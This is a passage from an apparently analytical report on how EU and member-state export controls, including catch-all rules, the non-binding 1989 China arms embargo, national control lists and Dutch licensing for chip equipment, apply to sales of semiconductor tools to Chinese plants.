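EU sanctions need unanimity. Russia's war of aggression in Europe gave member states a shared aim, which the auditors describe as making the war unviable for Russia. Member states have no comparable agreement on China's chip industry. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that the EU has told Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe.

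The military connection was also much easier to establish in Russia's case. Russia was using foreign components in weapons it fired at Ukraine, and the EU could name buyers for their part in the war effort. An advanced Chinese plant may sell mostly phone chips, so the case for naming it depends on predicting how its technology will serve China's armed forces. An allied government could accept that prediction in general and still doubt that it justifies cutting off a particular plant.

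European toolmakers also have much to lose in China, which can retaliate against export controls. In 2026, an EU sanctions package against Russia also named 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. In response, China banned exports of dual-use items to 14 EU entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026). The ban also forbids companies and individuals outside China to pass Chinese-made dual-use items to them. China would have a much larger interest in defending its leading chip plants than in defending the companies named in the Russia sanctions.

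## The catch-all rules shared by all EU states

The common European catch-all is in Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*. It covers dual-use items that are not on Annex I, the EU's common control list. The regulation defines dual-use items broadly, so Article 4 can extend to most of what a chip plant buys, from deposition tools to valves.

Under Article 4, the exporter of an unlisted item needs a licence (an "authorisation" in EU terminology) if its national authority has told it that the item is or may be intended, wholly or partly, for one of three end uses. These are weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, military end use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods that left a member state illegally. Making advanced chips is not one of them, so a government that wants to use Article 4 to stop a sale to a chip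 plant has to connect the sale to one of the three.

### The three end uses

Article 4(1)(a) covers use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or with missiles capable of delivering them. For the weapons, the activities covered include development, production, storage and detection. It applies to every destination, whether or not an arms embargo is in force.

The phrase "in connection with" is loose enough that it could cover chipmaking tools, even though they are not built into warheads. If the Dutch authorities had evidence that a Chinese plant makes guidance chips for nuclear missiles, they could plausibly inform a toolmaker that its next shipment may be intended for use in connection with producing those missiles. It would not matter that the same machine also makes phone chips, because partial use is enough.

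Article 4 is harder to apply to a plant with no known weapons customer. The US government justifies its own plant rule partly by arguing that advanced chips in general support China's WMD programmes, but that argument is probably too general for Article 4. BAFA's *Die neue EU-Dual-Use-Verordnung* (2021), the German licensing office's guide to the regulation, discusses the same phrase in the rule on cyber-surveillance items. BAFA looks at the intended use in the particular case and considers an abstract risk of misuse insufficient. If authorities apply the same approach to Article 4, they need evidence about the plant, or at least its customers.

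Article 4(1)(b) covers military end use, but only if the buyer's country or the country of destination is under an arms embargo. The definition of military end use has three parts:

- **Incorporation into listed military items.** A chip or an engine can end up inside a missile or a ship. A chip tool stays in the factory, so this part does not cover it.
- **Use of "production, test or analytical equipment and components therefor" to develop, produce or maintain listed military items.** This fits chip tools and their spare parts, provided that the plant's output is military.
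- **Use of unfinished products in a plant that produces listed military items.** Blank wafers might qualify, but a finished pump would not.

The second part matters most for toolmakers, and whether it applies depends on what the plant makes. Military lists generally include electronics specially designed for military use. If a plant makes a radar chip of that kind, an etching tool on its production line is production equipment for a military item. If the plant makes an ordinary processor that a missile factory later buys, the tool has produced a civil item. An authority could still argue that the tool indirectly helps to produce the missile, but the toolmaker could credibly reply that the missile factory is a different plant with its own production equipment.

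The third part is the closest Article 4 comes to a facility-based control, because it depends on the kind of plant. But a foundry that sells mainly to phone makers is not obviously "a plant for the production of military items", even if it has one defence customer.

Article 4(1)(c) covers parts for military items that left a member state without a licence or in breach of one. For example, if someone had smuggled a radar out of France, an unlisted circuit board to repair it could need a licence. The rule applies even if the destination is not under an arms embargo. A chip tool is not a part of any such item, so the provision has almost no relevance to chip plants.

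### Who has to act, and when

Under the informed trigger, the authority does not have to prove a forbidden end use, only that the items "may be intended" for one. Article 4 also does not limit a notice to a single shipment, so an authority could presumably tell a company that it needs a licence for every unlisted item it sells to a named plant. For that company, the notice would work much like a facility-based control. But the authority would have to justify the claim that those items may serve one of the three end uses, and write to each supplier separately.

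The knowledge trigger in Article 4(2) is weaker than the informed trigger. It applies when an exporter is aware that the items "are intended" for one of the three end uses, while the informed trigger also covers items that "may be" intended for them. The exporter must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. *Dual-Use Items*, guidance from Austria's economy ministry (BMWET), specifies that the notification must come before the export.

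BAFA interprets "aware" as positive knowledge, equivalent to direct intent in criminal law. An exporter who merely thinks a forbidden end use is possible, or who is negligently ignorant of it, has no duty to report it. But BAFA also treats exporters as aware if they know of sources that would give them the answer and could consult those sources without special effort. So a German toolmaker that already has a customer report could not safely leave it unopened. BAFA's guide is not binding, and BAFA warns that investigators and courts may take a different view.

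This standard is much looser than section 744.23 of the American regulations, where reason to believe is enough. A German supplier that only suspects a forbidden end use can export an unlisted tool without telling anyone.

Article 4(3) lets member states also require a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspecting that the items are or may be intended for one of the three end uses. This lowers the standard of knowledge and imposes a licence requirement without the exporter first having to notify the authority, but it adds no new end use. The Netherlands, Germany and France had not adopted the option, according to a May 2026 notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

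### Whether China is under an arms embargo

The leaders of the then twelve member states met in Madrid on 26 and 27 June 1989, three weeks after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests. In the European Council's *Council of Ministers Declaration on China* (1989), they condemned "the brutal repression taking place in China" and asked the Chinese authorities to stop the executions. They also halted military cooperation and adopted "an embargo on trade in arms with China", among other measures, according to SIPRI's *Western Arms Exports to China*, which was written when the previous dual-use regulation, from 2009, was in force.

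The embargo is still in place, but it does not count as one under Article 4. For the purposes of the regulation, the European Union recognises an arms embargo only if it comes from one of three sources:

- a decision or common position of the Council
- a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE)
- a binding resolution of the UN Security Council

The Madrid text is a declaration by the European Council, where heads of state and government meet, so it is none of these. The Council, where ministers adopt EU law, is a separate body. The title of the archived text does name the Council of Ministers, but even a declaration by that body would be neither a decision nor a common position. SIPRI points out that the declaration predates the EU's common foreign and security policy, which began with the Maastricht Treaty in 1993, and concludes that it does not legally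 bind member states.

Richard Grimmett, a US congressional researcher, told the Senate that the EU's later embargo on Burma was set out in a binding common position, which specified bans on military technical assistance and on maintaining weapons. The embargo on China has no such text. An analysis by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, published with its *Madrid Declaration of June 27, 1989 (English Text)*, describes the embargo as resting on "a single sentence in a policy document".

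Governments disagree about what the embargo on China covers because the EU has no detailed common definition and each member state interprets the term under its own law, according to the Swedish government's *Sanctions against China*. Germany applies the embargo to everything on the military part of its export list, including military trucks, according to SIPRI. The Dutch foreign ministry bans lethal weapons and their parts, but may license other military goods.

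SIPRI found that the catch-all for unlisted goods in the 2009 regulation did not extend to China, and that Germany interpreted it the same way. BAFA notes that the 2021 regulation kept the content of the earlier definition of an arms embargo. The new regulation therefore left this gap in coverage of China in place.

The Dutch government confirmed this interpretation in November 2025, in written answers to the television programme Nieuwsuur (2025). The journalists had asked whether exporters must report known military end use in China, since the government's enterprise agency says an arms embargo applies there. The foreign ministry replied that the embargo is only a political declaration and does not meet the regulation's definition. Exporters to China therefore have no duty to report military end use, though many do so anyway. They must still report signs of a link to weapons of mass destruction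 or their means of delivery.

The argument that the China embargo now rests on a common position is weak. A binding 2008 Common Position on arms exports commits member states to refuse licences for military goods if the exports would breach EU embargoes. SIPRI concludes that even countries that joined the EU after 1989 must therefore take the China embargo into account. But the 2008 text governs how member states treat existing embargoes and does not itself impose one on China.

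Article 15 of the dual-use regulation requires governments to consider the Common Position when they decide licence applications, and the Dutch ministry told Nieuwsuur that it takes the arms embargo into account for dual-use goods. The embargo can help to justify refusing a licence for a listed machine, but it cannot make an unlisted machine need a licence.

### What follows for sales to China

Article 4(1)(b) does not apply to China. Suppose a Dutch company knows that its unlisted measuring tool will go to a Chinese factory that makes only electronics for air-to-air missiles. The tool meets the definition of military end use because it is test equipment for the production of military items. But the provision does not require the company to report the sale or allow the government to demand a licence. If the factory's electronics were for nuclear missiles, Article 4(1)(a) would apply.

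This gap mattered long before the dispute about chips. From 1994, the German company MTU supplied diesel engines for Chinese naval vessels, including a type used in Song-class submarines, though Chinese factories probably built most of them under licence. SIPRI reports that the engines were not on any control list because they were not specially designed or modified for military use. Fitting an engine in a submarine clearly counts as incorporation into a military item, so if China had been under an arms embargo that met the EU definition, the authorities could have required a licence for exports from Germany.

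The United States tightened its own controls on military end use in China in 2007, partly to implement the 2003 Wassenaar Statement on unlisted goods, and urged other governments to do the same. SIPRI judges that these efforts were largely unsuccessful. The Wassenaar Statement would have allowed a broader European rule, because it lets a government base controls on a regional embargo that it follows voluntarily, which the EU definition does not allow.

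Britain, which had inherited the EU catch-all, closed the gap by changing its law. In December 2021 a minister told the UK Parliament that a review had found "anomalies and inconsistencies" in the country's export controls, and that China would be added to the destinations subject to military end-use controls. According to the UK government's *NTE 2022/17* (2022), the change took effect on 19 May 2022 and did not alter the extent of Britain's partial arms embargo on China. The UK government's *Military end-use controls*, guidance that lists the embargoed destinations as of May 2026, includes chip design and manufacturing equipment among the kinds of item that the controls typically affect, based on licensing data since 2022.

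The EU has two main ways to do something similar. One is for the Council to turn the 1989 declaration into a binding decision, which would need unanimity and an agreed definition of the embargo's scope. Governments have disagreed even about keeping the embargo. Between 2003 and 2005, France and Germany wanted to lift it, but they dropped the idea amid American pressure, opposition in Europe and a Chinese law threatening force against Taiwan.

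Alternatively, the EU could amend the regulation. The Commission would have to propose the change, and the European Parliament and the Council would have to agree to it, with the Council deciding by a qualified majority of governments. Lawmakers could redefine "arms embargo" or add an end use that doesn't depend on one. They added such an end use in 2021 with Article 5, which covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items going to any country if they are intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An article on equipment for advanced chip production could follow the same model. Amending the regulation would not be quick, since negotiations on the 2021 version took several years.

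Redefining the embargo would achieve less than adding an end use. It would bring Chinese weapons factories, and perhaps plants that make specially designed military chips, under Article 4(1)(b), but most sales to commercial chip plants would still not be covered.

### Repairs, brokering and transit

A spare part that leaves the EU is an export, so the rules on listed and unlisted goods apply to it. Article 8 covers the work of service engineers under the term "technical assistance", which includes repair, maintenance, testing, training and advice by telephone.

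Article 8 applies to help provided from the EU, and to help that people or companies based in a member state provide abroad. It therefore covers a service engineer who lives in Eindhoven and flies to Shanghai to repair a scanner, and a company that trains Chinese technicians while they visit Europe. Unlike the American limits on US persons, the rule depends on residence, not nationality. A Dutch citizen who lives in Shanghai and works for a local service firm appears to fall outside it, even if the firm belongs to a European toolmaker.

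The conditions are much narrower than the definition. The shared EU rule requires a licence for technical assistance only if two things are true:

- The assistance relates to an item on the common control list.
- The authority has informed the provider that the item is or may be intended for one of the three end uses in Article 4.

A provider who is aware of such an end use must notify the authority, as an exporter must. Under Article 8, an engineer can service even a listed lithography scanner in a Chinese phone-chip plant without a licence, unless the authorities connect the scanner to weapons of mass destruction or, less plausibly, to illegally exported military goods. Military end use in China doesn't trigger the licence requirement either, because Article 8 covers the same end uses as Article 4.

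If the engineer passes on listed technology, that transfer may need its own export licence, unless the EU list's exemption for basic repair information applies. Article 8 has a similar exemption for the minimum assistance needed to install, operate, check or repair an item that the authorities have licensed for export.

The shared rule does not restrict the servicing of unlisted machines. Article 8(4) lets a member state extend the informed trigger to these machines, and Article 8(5) lets it add a suspicion test. Germany has national rules on technical assistance in addition to the EU's, as BAFA explains. A government that used Article 4 to block the export of an unlisted etching tool might therefore have no power to stop engineers from repairing an identical tool already in the plant, unless its national law covers such repairs.

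Similar rules apply to brokering and transit. Article 6 covers brokering, where an EU-based trader arranges or makes a sale of goods between two countries outside the EU, such as a used etching machine going from South Korea to China. Banks, insurers and transport companies that only support the deal do not count as brokers. Article 7 lets a government stop foreign goods passing through its territory, such as a Japanese deposition tool transferred between planes in Amsterdam. Both articles cover listed items intended for one of the three end uses, and member states may extend them to unlisted items.

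### How far one state's decision binds the others

Each company deals with the authority of the member state where it is based. If the Netherlands tells a Dutch supplier that an unlisted pump for a Chinese plant needs a licence, this does not oblige a German supplier of the same pump to apply for one.

The Dutch government must, however, tell the other member states and the Commission about the requirement, in particular the items and end users concerned, unless it considers the transaction too sensitive. The other states must give this information "due consideration" and pass it to their customs authorities, but they do not have to impose the same requirement.

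If the Dutch then refuse the licence, they must also notify the other governments. Another member state must consult the Dutch before deciding an application for an "essentially identical transaction". A transaction is essentially identical if the items have essentially the same technical characteristics and are going to the same end user or consignee. The Dutch then have ten working days to confirm that the two transactions match, and the governments can extend this period by up to thirty working days if they need more information. If the Dutch don't reply, the other state can assume that the transactions don't match.

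The other state may still approve the sale, but it must then notify all the member states and the Commission and explain its decision. This procedure is stronger than Wassenaar's because the consultation comes before the approval, but it only makes undercutting more awkward.

The procedure has a larger gap for unlisted goods. A government must consult only when it is about to decide on a licence application. A German supplier of an unlisted pump has no reason to apply unless the German authorities have also told it to, or have required a licence after it reported a forbidden end use. Without an application, Germany has no decision to consult the Dutch about, so the sale can go ahead without anyone formally overruling the Dutch refusal. Whether it does depends on what the Dutch government chose to share at the start and how seriously Germany considered it.

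A company might also try to avoid a Dutch order by sending the pump to an affiliate in Germany, which would then export it to China. Article 11 allows the Dutch government to require a licence for the transfer to Germany if the direct export would need a licence, no one will process the pump in Germany, and the company or the authorities know that the pump will leave the EU. The article does not cover pumps that the affiliate makes itself.

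One member state can block another's licence only when it is an individual licence for goods located in the objecting state. The licensing authority must consult that state, whose objection is binding. If a Dutch company needed a licence to ship a machine to China from a warehouse in Belgium, Belgium could stop the export. In other cases, a government that believes an export would harm its essential security interests can ask the licensing state to refuse or revoke the licence. The two must consult within ten working days, but the licensing state makes the final decision.

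## How European governments add their own controls on unlisted goods

Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation does not cover most sales to commercial chip plants because it requires a link to weapons. Article 9 lets a member state prohibit exports of unlisted dual-use items, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security (including the prevention of terrorism) or human rights. It requires neither a link to weapons nor an arms embargo on the destination. A government could therefore use it to restrict exports to a Chinese plant that makes only phone chips, if it could justify the measure on security grounds.

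The regulation does not define public security, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the term broadly. In the 1995 Werner case, about a furnace that a German company wanted to export to Libya, the court accepted that a serious disturbance to foreign relations or to the peaceful coexistence of nations can affect a member state's security. A government with some evidence that a plant's chips strengthen China's armed forces could probably meet that standard, but a purely commercial aim, such as holding back a rival of Europe's chipmakers, would not meet it.

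### How Article 10 lets one state borrow another's list

A measure under Article 9 binds only the exporters of the state that adopts it. If the Netherlands puts a machine on its national list, a German company can still sell a similar one to the same customer. Article 10 gives the German government a quick way to prevent this. An exporter in Germany needs a licence for an item outside the common EU list if two conditions hold:

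- Another member state requires a licence for the item under a national list that the Commission has published.
- The German authority has informed the exporter that the item is or may be intended for a use of concern for public security or human rights.

For example, a company in Dresden might have an order from an advanced Chinese plant for a deposition tool that meets an entry on the Dutch list but none on the EU list. Under Article 10, BAFA, the German licensing office, can use the Dutch technical description, make its own judgement about the end use, and require a German licence by writing to the company. Until BAFA writes, the company can export the tool even if it knows exactly what the plant makes, because that knowledge doesn't trigger Article 10. If the tool were not on the Dutch list, BAFA would have to rely on Article 4, which requires a link to weapons, or on a separate German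 power.

Article 10 could spread one state's chip controls across the EU quite quickly. The government that knows the technology best drafts the entry, and the other 26 can apply it without Russia's agreement in Wassenaar or a change to the EU list. But Article 10 only works for items on a national list. If the Dutch list has no entry for a standard pump, no other government can use that list to stop the pump's export.

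A national control also has to appear in the European Commission's compilation of national control lists before other member states can apply it under Article 10. The Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) explains that Article 10 relies on this compilation, not on the Commission's separate note of all national measures, which has no legal effect in other member states. The first compilation appeared in October 2023. Spain, the Netherlands and Finland contributed to the latest one, according to Lester's *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Germany and France also have national controls on chip equipment, but these are not in the compilation, so other governments apparently cannot apply them.

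When the Commission reviewed the system in early 2024, most member states were applying the compilation through individual letters to exporters, or planned to. Some had to use letters because their national law did not allow a public rule under Article 10. The Commission warned that letters are laborious and may not reach every company that makes the item. Letters are also confidential, so a company cannot look up which controls apply in which country. A government must tell the others when it refuses a licence on the basis of another state's list, but not when it approves the sale or ignores the list, so the Dutch government may never learn whether Germany applies the Dutch list.

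### What governments have adopted since 2022

Member states have used their options under the regulation much more in the past few years. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2022) listed eight states that had adopted the suspicion test in Article 4(3), which requires a licence when an exporter merely suspects a forbidden end use. The 2026 notice of the same title lists 16, counting Belgium, where only Flanders and Wallonia apply the test. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden joined the list. The Netherlands changed from "yes" to "no", and neither notice explains why.

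This matters little for chip plants, because the suspicion test adds no new end use. An Italian company that is certain its unlisted tool will make advanced phone chips in China does not have to report the export.

The number of states with measures under Article 9 rose from 11 to 19 over the same period. The eight additions were Denmark, Spain, Italy, Lithuania, Hungary, Slovenia, Finland and Sweden. However, ten of the 19 report only that their law allows such controls, while the other nine report controls on particular goods.

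The kind of goods has changed as well. In 2022 the German list covered items such as trucks for North Korea and telephone surveillance systems, and the French controls covered helicopters and tear gas. Both countries have since added chip equipment and quantum computers. These are the national controls most relevant to chips:

| State | What the national control covers |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography, deposition, etching and measurement equipment for advanced chips |
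| Germany | Certain dry etching tools and electron microscopes; technology for making chips with gate-all-around transistors, a recent design |
| France | Equipment to design, produce, test and inspect advanced electronic components |
| Spain | Chip manufacturing and inspection equipment |
| Finland | High-performance chips, such as those used for AI, and related computers |
| Lithuania | Broad customs categories, including all chipmaking machinery |

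Some of these national controls were a stopgap until the EU adopted its 500-series. Finland reports that the new EU entries have replaced most of its list. Denmark has withdrawn its list entirely, according to Lester's *Denmark adopts EU export control list and withdraws national control list* (2026).

Lithuania prohibits the export of certain listed goods by road across its borders with non-EU states. The government adopted the ban in 2023 to limit the ability of foreign states to wage war on Ukraine. The list uses customs codes instead of technical thresholds, so it covers ordinary valves, ball bearings, filters and electric motors as well as chipmaking machines and their parts. Normal list controls miss many of these goods.

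Governments can also limit national controls to particular destinations. Italy requires a licence for certain small aircraft engines only if they are going to Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan, and several German entries apply only to Iran. A government could combine the Italian and Lithuanian approaches and require a licence for all chipmaking machinery and parts going to China. The rule would cover exports to old plants as well as advanced ones, so officials would have to distinguish between them when deciding applications. It would also affect far more trade than Lithuania's rule does, which is probably a larger obstacle than Article 9.

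### Powers to stop a single sale

Some governments can act against an unlisted item without putting it on any list. Germany has two such powers in addition to the EU catch-all.

Section 9 of the German Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance is a narrow control that does not apply to chip plants. It covers unlisted items for nuclear installations in nine countries, including Iran, Pakistan and North Korea but not China. An exporter needs a licence if BAFA, the German export control agency, has informed it that the items are for such a use. An exporter that is itself aware of such a use must notify BAFA.

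The other power is extremely broad. Under section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, the government can restrict a transaction by administrative order to avert a danger to Germany's essential security interests, its foreign relations, public order or the peaceful coexistence of nations. The section does not mention weapons, embargoes or types of item. As worded, it could allow Germany to stop a pump or spare part from going to an advanced Chinese plant, or an engineer from visiting one.

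However, the danger has to arise "in an individual case", so Germany would need to explain why a particular pump for a particular plant is dangerous, and do so again for the next supplier. An exporter that has received no government order has no duty under section 6 to apply for a licence or investigate its customer. The power works well for blocking an occasional sale, but it would be a clumsy way to cut off a plant that buys thousands of parts from dozens of companies.

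Finland has a law closer to a general catch-all. The 2024 law, as summarised in the Official Journal, lets the authorities require a licence for an unlisted item whose possible use would seriously threaten the security of the public or the state. Luxembourg requires exporters to notify the authorities if they know or suspect that an unlisted item is likely to affect national or foreign security. Both rules test for a security threat rather than a weapons use, so they could in principle cover exports to a commercial chip plant. Neither country dominates any part of the chip equipment market, but their laws are evidence that EU membership does not prevent a government from having this kind of power.

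Article 10 refers only to national lists, so it does not help these broader powers to spread. If Finland required a licence for every unlisted item going to a named Chinese plant, Germany could not adopt that decision the way it could adopt a Finnish list entry, and would have to use its own law.

### What the EU's licensing figures show

According to the European Commission's June 2026 report on the dual-use regulation, member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade in 2024 and refused 487 transactions worth €0.2 billion. Individual licences for "other/non-listed items" were worth €3.2 billion, which could suggest heavy use of catch-alls.

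Most of that sum has little to do with catch-alls in the usual sense. The European Commission's *Comprehensive data sets related to export controls of dual-use items* (2026) divides licences for items outside the EU list into two categories, which together come to about €3.2 billion:

| Type of licence, 2024 | Number | Value | Largest totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-listed items | 161 | €263 million | France €137 million, Slovakia €63 million |
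| National control measure | 223 | €2.95 billion | France €2.03 billion, Spain €914 million |

The first category is the better measure of catch-all licences, and it accounts for about 0.3 per cent of all authorised dual-use trade. The Czech Republic issued 48 of the 161 licences, the Netherlands five and Germany none. Even this category may include cases outside Article 4, because the reporting definitions in Respectus' *EU*, a compliance company's collection of the rules, also include controls under Articles 5, 9 and 10 as catch-alls.

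The second category is also an unreliable measure of trade in nationally listed goods. The Netherlands reported €141,113 under national measures, far less than the price of one lithography machine, although its chip equipment list was in force throughout the year. It also reported €32.8 billion under global licences, which cover repeated exports by one company. Dutch officials presumably included most licences for the listed machines in that figure.

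The figures omit most of the information needed to judge how governments use catch-alls. The main report does not separate refusals for unlisted items from refusals for listed ones. None of the 19 data sets covers the letters that authorities send to exporters, the warnings that exporters send to authorities, or the sales that companies abandon during this process. The data sets break down individual licences by type of item and by destination, but not by both, so readers cannot tell how many of the 161 licences were for China, let alone for chip plants.

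Germany's zero is therefore hard to interpret. It could mean that BAFA hardly used the catch-all, that it refused every application that followed one of its letters, or that the companies gave up without applying. Licences record only sales that went ahead, so they are a poor measure of a control that officials may use mainly to stop sales.

The figures give a rough idea of overall licensing policy. Individual licences for China, the largest destination, were worth €9.6 billion, nearly 50 times the value of all the exports that member states refused, across all destinations. That total covers goods of every kind, from nuclear equipment to machine tools, so some governments may still be strict about advanced chip plants. But European governments as a whole are clearly not applying anything like the American presumption of denial to dual-use exports to China.

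The letters also take staff time. In 2024, member states had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering dual-use controls, who handled all kinds of licences.

### Britain's military end-use control on China

Britain extended its military end-use control to China in May 2022 without adding entries to any list, and widened the definition of military end use at the same time. The definition inherited from the EU covered parts and production equipment for military goods. Announcing the change in December 2021, the minister explained that this left out unlisted items that an embargoed country's armed forces, police or security services might use in other ways. The new definition covers these items and organisations that act on behalf of such forces. Medical supplies, food, clothing and other consumer goods are exempt. Officials apply the wider control case by case, by informing the exporter.

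The British control covers considerably more than EU law does. If a British company wants to send an unlisted etching tool to a Chinese factory that makes only missile electronics, officials can require a licence, but French officials could not do so under Article 4 for a similar export from France. The British control could also cover a tool for a research institute that works for the Chinese army, even if the institute does not use the tool to make weapons.

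It would still not cover every advanced chip plant. A plant that makes phone chips for civilian customers is not a military user, however advanced its process. If one of its customers is a defence contractor, officials could argue that the plant acts partly on the military's behalf, but the plant could reply that it sells the contractor the same chips as everyone else.

Little is public about how Britain uses the control. UK guidance lists chip equipment among the items typically affected, so officials have evidently applied the control to it. But the guidance does not show how many sales to China they have stopped, or whether any of the buyers were advanced plants.

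### Who should decide

The Commission's 2024 White Paper called for more coordination. It argued that governments could adopt national lists without consulting anyone, even though other member states might bear the consequences. China could retaliate against the whole EU for one member's control, and if it brought a case at the World Trade Organization, the Commission would have to defend the measure.

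The Commission also warned of "forum shopping", where trade moves to the member state with the weakest controls. In its example, a Spanish company that cannot export an item directly sells it to a customer in another member state, who then exports it legally. Article 11 allows governments to limit this by requiring a licence for transfers within the EU. According to the 2026 note in the Official Journal, Germany and the Netherlands have adopted such rules, but Spain, France and Italy have not, and Spain's lack of such a rule is part of the reason the loophole in the Commission's example exists.

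The Commission also believed that member states could better resist foreign pressure if they negotiated together. Allies may ask a single state to adopt controls that reflect the allies' own security assessments, while the target country threatens it with retaliation. Joint negotiation would help member states resist Washington as much as Beijing, so more coordination in Europe would not necessarily bring its controls closer to the American ones. A common position might well be more cautious than one the Dutch government would adopt alone.

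The case for national decisions starts with the EU treaties, which leave national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The state that hosts a toolmaker also usually understands the technology best, may hold intelligence that it does not want to share with 26 others, and loses the most if China retaliates. Consultation takes time, and if a draft leaks, buyers can stockpile before the control takes effect. The Commission, however, cites Court of Justice rulings that restrictions on dual-use exports belong to the EU's common trade policy even when their purpose is security. As a compromise, the regulation sets an EU framework but leaves states free to go further under Article 9.

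So far the states have given up very little of that freedom. In April 2025 the Commission recommended that governments share their plans and drafts for national control lists before adopting them. The Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on coordination of national control lists* (2025), the version that ministers approved, uses the phrase "on a voluntary basis" in eight of its 15 points. A government should consider comments from the others but keeps the right to adopt its list regardless. The annex also recommends steps to keep the discussions confidential, so governments evidently worry about leaks.

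The Commission had more success with its proposal to add items blocked in Wassenaar to the common EU list, where they became the 500-series. The White Paper also raised the possibility of a new legal provision for common EU controls independent of the international groups and called for an evaluation of the regulation in early 2025. According to Agence Europe (2026), the Commission was still consulting on the regulation's effectiveness in July 2026.

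## The Netherlands: licence orders for single cases and a national list for chip equipment

The Dutch government has two ways to control exports of a machine that is not on the EU list. It can order one exporter to apply for a licence for a particular sale, or it can put the type of machine on a Dutch list that binds every exporter in the country. As far as the public record shows, it has relied on the list for chip equipment.

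### The ad hoc licence requirement

Dutch officials call a licence order to a single exporter an "ad hoc licence requirement" or a "catch-all decision". They can issue one only on the grounds in Articles 4 and 5 of the EU dual-use regulation, so for an unlisted chip tool bound for China, the only realistic ground is a link to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them.

Dutch law adds the procedure and the penalties. The main instrument is the Strategic Goods Decree (the Staatsblad's *Besluit strategische goederen*, 2008), which is based on the General Customs Act. A separate Strategic Services Act contains further rules, and the Economic Offences Act makes it a crime to breach the decree, according to the Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State* (2024).

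The foreign ministry imposes the licence requirement. The exporter learns of its decision by telephone and registered letter, according to the Dutch government's *Do I need a licence to export dual-use goods*. The exporter then applies to the CDIU, a customs office that issues licences under the ministry's supervision.

The licence requirement covers a specific product going to a specific destination, and it does not prohibit the sale. *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2024*, the Dutch government's annual report on export controls, explains that officials may still grant a licence if safeguards reduce the risk of an unwanted end use. They can also impose the requirement on goods that only pass through the Netherlands.

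Official sources differ on how much evidence is needed. The annual report refers to information that the goods "will" serve a forbidden end use, while the online guidance also mentions indications that they "might". The EU regulation requires only that they "may be intended" for one. If the annual report reflects practice, the ministry waits for stronger evidence than the law requires. Some of the ministry's evidence comes from the civilian and military intelligence services, which share a unit on weapons proliferation, according to the Dutch government's *User Guide on Strategic Goods and Services* (2013).

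A company can object if the government refuses a licence, except in cases involving arms embargoes, according to the Dutch government's *How can I obtain an export licence for strategic goods*. An order to apply for a licence is also a decision about an individual company, so the company can presumably contest it under general administrative law, though it might struggle if the evidence were secret.

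### Few licences and an unknown number of orders

In 2024 the Netherlands granted five licences under catch-all decisions, worth €7 million in total, and refused none. It granted 855 dual-use licences of all kinds, worth €34.3 billion, and refused 13 applications.

The number of orders the ministry issued may not match the five licences, since some companies may not apply and one order could lead to several licences. The broadcaster NOS (2025) asked the ministry how often it had imposed an ad hoc requirement, and how often it had done so to stop Chinese parties from obtaining Dutch technology. Officials declined to answer because they considered the information confidential.

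They did disclose that they granted 740 ordinary dual-use licences for China between October 2020 and October 2025, but would not say how many they had refused. The total includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, which makes it a poor measure of trade with mainland China. According to the annual report, Dutch companies exported €2.3 billion of dual-use goods to Taiwan in 2024 and €250 million to China. The figure for China may be incomplete, because the national chip list does not carry the reporting obligation that applies under the EU regulation.

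In October 2025, 41 companies held 55 active global licences for China. Some global licences name no customers. The exporter then checks its own customers under a compliance programme, and the licence excludes military end users and military end use. The government can therefore use licence conditions to restrict military end use of listed goods in China, although the EU catch-all gives it no such power over unlisted goods.

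In an investigation of sales to China's defence industry, NOS reported that in 2024 ASML had supplied unlisted parts for lithography machines to Chinese customers with ties to that industry. One customer was a research institute of the electronics group CETC that, according to NOS, works on military applications such as radar. The institute received a part for adjusting a chip machine, and experts consulted by NOS considered that part crucial.

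The ministry had earlier told NOS that supplies to the Chinese defence industry were undesirable, partly because China cooperates militarily with Russia. It declined to discuss individual companies, but replied that parts on neither the EU list nor the Dutch one need no licence, even if a machine cannot work without them. Some of these parts are available worldwide and easy to replace, so officials think controlling them would achieve little. This argument is reasonable for a standard valve but weaker for a part that only ASML can supply.

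NOS also reported that a quantum research institute in Shenzhen had received a deep ultraviolet machine from ASML in 2024, and inferred that the ministry had licensed it. But the machine may not have needed a licence, because Dutch controls cover only the more precise machines of this type.

### How the national list grew

The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, signed the first version of the list in June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. Under the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), exporters need a licence to send the following equipment to any destination outside the EU:

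- scanners that can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align layers to within 1.50 nanometres, and any scanner with a wavelength below 193 nanometres
- pellicles for extreme ultraviolet lithography, and equipment for making them
- tools for growing crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium at 685 °C or below
- tools for depositing the metals that set the voltage at which a transistor switches
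- tools for filling gaps of less than 25 nanometres between metal lines with insulating material

The list also covers related software, technology and specially designed parts.

In the explanatory note, Schreinemacher argued that this equipment is used to make advanced chips, which can contribute crucially to high-grade military systems and weapons of mass destruction. The government therefore needed to check the end user and end use before each export. She added that uncontrolled exports could have "other, significant" long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies, but did not specify them. She expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that.

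A year later her successor, Reinette Klever, extended the list to scanners that align layers less precisely, with an error above 1.50 nanometres but no more than 2.40. From 7 September 2024, companies needed a Dutch licence to export them. The Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) names no models, but the new entry covers ASML's 1970i and 1980i. The amendment also widened one of the deposition entries by lowering a temperature threshold from 45 °C to 30 °C.

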